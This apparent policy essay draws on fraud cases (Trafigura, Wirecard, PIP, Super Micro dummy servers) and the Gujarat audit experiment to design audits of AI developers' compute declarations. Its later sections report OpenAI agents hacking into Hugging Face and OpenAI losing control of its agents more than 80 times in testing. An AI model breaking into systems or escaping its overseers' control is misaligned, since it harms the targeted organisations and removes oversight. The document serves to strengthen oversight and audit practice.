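Asking the issuer to confirm a declaration is not enough if the issuer never saw the goods. In 2022 the commodity trader Trafigura paid about $500 million for 107 cargoes of nickel from companies linked to the businessman Prateek Gupta. It later resold nearly all the metal in 91 of them for just under $10 million, about 2% of what it had paid. *Trafigura v Gupta* (Saini, 2026), the High Court judgment on the case, describes in unusual detail how this happened.

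Most of Trafigura's nickel purchases were in effect loans to Gupta's companies, secured by the cargo. Trafigura bought cargoes that were already at sea, and Gupta's companies agreed to buy them back later at a higher price. Trafigura raised most of the money by transferring the bills of lading to Citibank. While the buy-backs continued, nobody needed to open a container.

The bills of lading, invoices and insurance certificates all listed high-grade nickel, but they all used the sellers' description. Trafigura's contracts also required certificates of analysis before payment. In September 2022 a trader discovered that these were missing for about three-quarters of the cargo Trafigura had paid for. Insisting on them would probably not have exposed the fraud, because when Trafigura did ask for certificates, Gupta's companies produced some that appeared to come from the manufacturer, including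 for a shipment that was really stainless steel. The judge noted that nobody could match a certificate to a cargo without inspecting the metal.

Trafigura's finance staff had noticed oddities two years earlier. Voyages took up to six months, and the sellers were paying about 5% above a benchmark interest rate for financing, while Trafigura could borrow at 0.75% above it. One bank had asked why Trafigura wanted to finance two containers that held almost equal quantities of the same brand and were travelling in opposite directions. Gupta argued in court that Trafigura had ignored such signs because two of its employees were part of the scheme. Saini rejected that argument and accepted that the company had believed the bills of lading protected it. But even an honest lender has good reason to open a container when it cannot explain why the borrower wants the loan.

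Citibank began insisting on inspections in October 2022. Gupta's side offered two cargoes for inspection, but wanted to use a firm that the Indian authorities had penalised for earlier false declarations. When Trafigura insisted on its own inspectors, Gupta's side objected to moving the same two cargoes. The judge concluded that Gupta's side had planned to obtain a false report from a friendly inspector. On 9 November, Trafigura had a sample of containers opened in Rotterdam, and the inspectors found what appeared to be carbon steel.

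Citibank had already stopped financing the trades, and its last loans had matured on 4 November, so Trafigura bore the loss. Trafigura can now pursue Gupta and his companies for about $500 million, according to GTR's *Trafigura wins blockbuster Gupta fraud claim*. NDTV's *Indian Businessman Refused Permission To Appeal In Trafigura Nickel Fraud Suit* reports that Gupta failed to get permission to appeal. A Dubai court convicted him of forgery in 2024 over the same trades, but he won his appeal, according to GTR's *Gupta was convicted, then acquitted, in Dubai over Trafigura fraud*.

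In a few trades, another company held a second set of bills of lading for the same containers. A developer could similarly cite one block of rented chip time to account for its work on two different models. To catch this, an official would have to keep a register of the chip-hours each developer has already cited.

### Wirecard's missing €1.9 billion

Auditors' standard protection against forged bank documents is to get confirmation directly from the bank, and the international standard ISA 505 requires them to control the whole confirmation process. The collapse of Wirecard, a German payments company, shows the risk of having an intermediary between the auditor and the bank.

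Wirecard's financial statements included large sums that a trustee supposedly held for it in Asian bank accounts. Its auditor, EY, approved the statements for years, and investors and banks relied on them. The Financial Times reported in June 2020 that for three years EY had failed to ask a Singapore bank directly about the money, and had instead relied on documents and screenshots from the trustee and Wirecard.

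By the time of the 2019 audit, Wirecard supposedly held €1.9 billion at two banks in the Philippines. Both banks said that Wirecard was not their client and that the documents were false. EY refused to sign the accounts on 18 June 2020. Four days later Wirecard admitted that the money probably did not exist, and it filed for insolvency that week. Its former chief executive, Markus Braun, has denied wrongdoing. His trial in Munich began in December 2022.

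Wirecard's shareholders and lenders bore most of the loss. The company's market value had peaked at about €24 billion in 2018. In 2023 Germany's audit regulator fined EY, Wirecard's auditor, €500,000 and barred it from taking on new audits of public-interest companies for two years.

A reseller of cloud computing could play the same role as Wirecard's trustee. If a developer rents chips through a reseller, the reseller's confirmation is only the reseller's claim, so the official still has to ask the company that runs the chips.

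### What TÜV Rheinland had certified

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French manufacturer, sold breast implants filled with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical silicone it had declared. EU rules required an outside body to approve PIP's quality system, and PIP hired the German certifier TÜV Rheinland. TÜV's approval allowed PIP to put the European CE mark on its implants. Surgeons and patients relied on the mark, and many probably assumed somebody had tested the product.

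TÜV made eight visits between 1998 and 2008, all announced in advance. It never inspected PIP's business records or had the implants tested. PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, told police that he had ordered staff to hide the evidence before the inspectors came. The French medical regulator discovered the unapproved silicone during an inspection in 2010, after surgeons had reported that many implants were rupturing. PIP went bankrupt. Hundreds of thousands of women around the world had its implants, and many had surgery to remove them.

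Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient, sued TÜV for €40,000. In February 2017 the EU Court of Justice ruled that the medical-device directive gave certifiers no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine the devices or read the manufacturer's business records. But a certifier with evidence that a device might not comply had to take all the steps necessary to meet its obligations. The court left it to national law to decide when a certifier that failed in its duties must compensate patients. Germany's highest civil court rejected Schmitt's claim later that year. In 2021, however, the Paris Court of Appeal found TÜV negligent towards other women.

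The ruling was a reasonable reading of the directive, but it meant that the certifier patients depended on had to investigate further only if it already had grounds for suspicion. Business records could have provided those grounds, because PIP was buying far too little medical silicone for the number of implants it sold. An official could check a developer's declared compute in the same way, by comparing it with all the chips the developer rented. The EU changed the rules in 2017, and certifiers must now visit unannounced at least once every five years and test a sample of the devices.

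The audit that Illinois requires does not examine the compute figure, so someone who reads that a developer has passed it could make the same mistake as PIP's patients.

### Dummy servers for the inspectors

Companies sometimes show inspectors the wrong thing. US prosecutors allege that between 2024 and 2025 a company in Southeast Asia ordered about $2.5 billion of servers from the American manufacturer Super Micro, and that many went on to China in breach of export controls. Servers worth more than $510 million reached China, according to TechRadar's *The biggest heist of the US-China Chip War*. The buyer allegedly falsely named itself as the end user in documents, according to the Azerbaijani news site Haqqin.az's *Контрабанда на миллиарды*.

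Super Micro's compliance staff and the US Commerce Department relied on these documents. Both could also inspect the servers, so the conspirators allegedly kept thousands of empty server cases in a warehouse. Tom's Hardware's *Supermicro employees accused of smuggling $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia hardware* (2026) reports that security cameras recorded workers loosening the serial-number stickers on the real servers with hair dryers and moving them to the empty cases. A seller's duty to follow up on red flags gave little protection here, because one of the accused is Super Micro's co-founder Wally Liaw, and the defendants allegedly pressed the compliance staff to release shipments faster.

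Willy Sun, a contractor whom prosecutors call a fixer, pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls. The indictment accuses him of helping stage dummy servers in December 2025 and of lying to a Commerce Department officer during an inspection, according to Reuters' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. Liaw pleaded not guilty, and his trial was due to begin on 2 November. The third defendant, Steven Chang, was still a fugitive in October, according to Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China*. Super Micro is not a defendant and says the three men broke its rules.

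No customer in this chain had a reason to complain, since the buyers in China received what they wanted and Super Micro was paid. The harm fell on the American public, whose government had restricted the exports for security reasons, and to some extent on Super Micro's shareholders, who have sued the company. Similarly, if a developer made a false compute declaration, its customers would still have a working model and no reason to investigate how it was trained.

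An inspector should therefore test what a machine does instead of reading its label. For instance, he could pick a few servers, switch them on, disconnect them from outside networks, and have their chips sign a random number he has just chosen. An empty case can't do this, and without a network connection it couldn't pass the number to a real server elsewhere to be signed.

### The Gujarat experiment

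Wirecard and PIP each paid their own auditors, EY and TÜV Rheinland respectively. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) provides the best evidence on whether such payments distort audits and how to prevent this. It reports an experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, conducted with the state's pollution regulator.

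Since 1996, Gujarat had required highly polluting plants to hire a private auditor, who was supposed to measure their pollution three times a year. An auditor who filed false reports could lose its licence, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, less than the measurements alone would usually have cost, so some auditors were evidently not taking all of them.

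The experiment covered all 473 plants subject to these audits in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers chose about half at random to follow new rules for two years, 2009 and 2010:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees ($900), enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
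- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, without warning and typically within about ten days.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to the repeated ones earned more. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at a sample of the other plants, which showed how reliable the ordinary audits were.

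| Finding | Ordinary audits | Audits under the new rules |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' readings of airborne particles that were just under the legal limit (75–100% of it) | 73% | 39% |
| Repeated readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Extra readings, across all pollutants, that auditors reported as legal but the repeat visits did not support | 29 percentage points | About 5 percentage points |

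Under the ordinary system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for airborne particles, but 59% of the repeated readings were above it. The auditors' readings clustered just under the limit, which could have happened because plants cleaned up only as much as the law required. But the repeated readings showed no such cluster, which ruled this out. If developers' declared compute bunches just under 10^25 FLOP, officials could use the same test by investigating a random sample of those declarations.

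The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm reported higher pollution where the new rules applied, so better auditors do not explain the result. About six months after the last audits, an independent survey also found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules than at the others. The dirtiest plants improved most, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for them.

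Duflo and colleagues could not separate the effects of the four changes because they introduced them together. They argue that the changes depend on one another. Higher fees alone would leave auditors free to take the money and still please the plant, and repeat visits alone would do little if plants could keep hiring lenient auditors. There is weaker, non-experimental evidence that the accuracy bonus helped by itself.

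### What AI audits can borrow from Gujarat

Gujarat's old safeguards failed because plants still chose and paid their auditors, and nobody checked the auditors' work. Illinois and California also let developers choose and pay their auditors. Paying auditors from a common fund, or having the regulator name them, would address that, but a regulator copying the Gujarat experiment would also have another team repeat part of each audit.

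A second team can easily repeat some parts of an AI audit. If the developer keeps a copy of the exact model, the team can rerun a random selection of the capability tests. It should examine the auditor's evidence as well as the conclusion, since a correct conclusion can rest on a weak argument, as METR found when it reviewed Anthropic's report.

Training compute is harder to check independently than factory emissions. A factory chimney still gives off smoke ten days later, so the engineering colleges could measure it with their own instruments. A training run is over by the time the second team arrives, so the team's check is independent only if it can use the cloud provider's records or ones that the developer cannot alter.

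The small number of frontier developers is another difficulty. In the experiment's first year, 42 audit firms worked on the plants, so the researchers could compare auditors and replace poor ones. With perhaps ten developers and fewer qualified auditors, random assignment would have few auditors to draw from, and a regulator would need years to learn which ones were accurate. The plants were also small, with less than about $2 million invested in each. A frontier developer could offer an auditor's staff well-paid jobs, which neither random assignment nor central payment would prevent.

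The regulator's penalties mattered too. In the year before the experiment, the regulator had cut off water or electricity to about a tenth of the plants, so they had good reason to fear an honest report. Developers will respond in the same way only if they expect regulators to act on what auditors find.

The experiment improved the accuracy of the audits but not their coverage. Each year, between a quarter and a third of the plants submitted no audit report, and the new rules did not clearly change that share. Some of those plants had closed or were not subject to the requirement, while others risked the penalty. Better incentives for auditors would likewise not help with a developer that never declares its model.

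### Employees who know what is missing

Someone inside the company usually knows about an undeclared training run or a false document, but a tip-off is useful only if the person who receives it investigates the company instead of whoever reported the problem. At Wirecard, a lawyer in the Singapore office, Pav Gill, collected evidence of fraud, and the Financial Times published reports based on it from early 2019, well over a year before the collapse. The German financial regulator responded by temporarily banning investors from betting against Wirecard's shares and filing a criminal complaint against two of the newspaper's journalists.

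The EU's whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026. It protects employees, contractors and former staff who had reasonable grounds to believe their report was true. They may report inside the company or go straight to the authorities, and the AI Office has a channel for anonymous reports. If an employer later dismisses a whistleblower, it has to prove that it had another reason. The directive protects disclosures to the press only in some circumstances, for example if the authorities failed to act on an earlier report.

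California's SB 53 has narrower whistleblower rules for frontier developers. It protects employees whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, if they reasonably believe that the company poses a specific and substantial catastrophic danger or has broken the Act. They can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or people inside the company with the power to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. An engineer who runs the clusters and knows about an undeclared training run might not qualify, although California's general whistleblower law protects any employee who reports a suspected violation to a government agency.

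SB 53 does not include outside evaluators in its list of recipients for protected disclosures. An employee who tells METR about a false statement therefore has weaker legal protection than one who tells the attorney general, even if the company invited METR to evaluate its models.

### OpenAI's dismissals

News broke in early October 2026 that OpenAI had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been its main technical contact with METR during the investigation of the July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. He wrote that OpenAI told him verbally that it had fired him for how he communicated with METR, but did not specify what he had said or when. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Korbak believes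 the real reason was his repeated warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.

Balesni wrote that OpenAI had accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, the three dismissed researchers warned that the firings had made former colleagues afraid to speak. They added that Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

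OpenAI gave a different account, saying that a thorough investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and had uncovered a significant breach of trust beyond what their letter described. It said that it had not dismissed them for raising safety concerns and had never dismissed anyone for doing so. It also praised the researchers' contributions and repeated its commitment to bring in outside assessors, according to the statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*.

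Outsiders cannot tell which account is right, because OpenAI has not disclosed what information it says the researchers mishandled. A company must be able to dismiss staff who give away its secrets, but OpenAI also removed the person who knew most about what METR had asked and what OpenAI had answered. Employees who deal with evaluators now know that such contact can end in dismissal, and they cannot learn from the published statements what they are allowed to share. OpenAI could reduce the damage by stating in writing what staff may share with each evaluator and by having an independent party review any dismissal connected with an evaluation.

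Korbak also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to pull back from METR. In November OpenAI included METR among its four outside evaluators, but for narrower work than METR had proposed.

### California's allegation that OpenAI misled the public

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident, alleging false statements. Bonta's office accuses OpenAI of having "misled and endangered the public", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that the filing describes the company's promises about safety and security as deceptive. AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026) quotes the filing's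 phrase "misleading statements to consumers and the public".

These allegations, on which no court has ruled, concern how safely OpenAI developed and tested its models. The press accounts mention no false compute figure. Part of the state's evidence came from OpenAI, which told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). OpenAI replied that it had made an extensive and transparent effort to deal with the problem, and that the suit singled it out over a challenge every major AI laboratory has identified.

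The state is seeking penalties of $2,500 per violation. At that rate, 1,000 violations would come to only $2.5 million, so the threat to OpenAI depends much more on whether the court orders it to change its practices or give up profits. The case could make developers warier of volunteering information about incidents. A regulator that wants candid reports should therefore punish a false public promise more severely than an incident the developer promptly disclosed.

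### Recurring causes and their signs

| Cause | Sign to look for | What exposed or reduced the problem |
|---|---|---|
| The issuer depends on the declarant | The declarant chooses and pays the issuer, or objects when somebody else appoints one | In Gujarat, random assignment, central payment and repeat checks cut false reports by about 80% |
| Several documents have one source | Everything agrees, but each description comes from the declarant | Trafigura had containers opened by inspectors it had chosen |
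| Nobody checks with the supposed issuer | Confirmations arrive through the declarant or an intermediary | HSBC asked the named buyers, and the Philippine banks disowned Wirecard's documents |
| The scope is narrower than readers assume | A certificate covers a procedure, and nobody has tested the product | French officials inspected PIP's factory, and the EU later required unannounced visits and product tests |
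| The inspector sees a substitute | The declarant prepares the items, and the inspector reads only labels | Security cameras recorded workers moving serial numbers to dummy servers |
| Insiders know but cannot safely speak | Staff need approval to talk, or lose their jobs after talking to an examiner | Pav Gill took his evidence about Wirecard to journalists, who published it |
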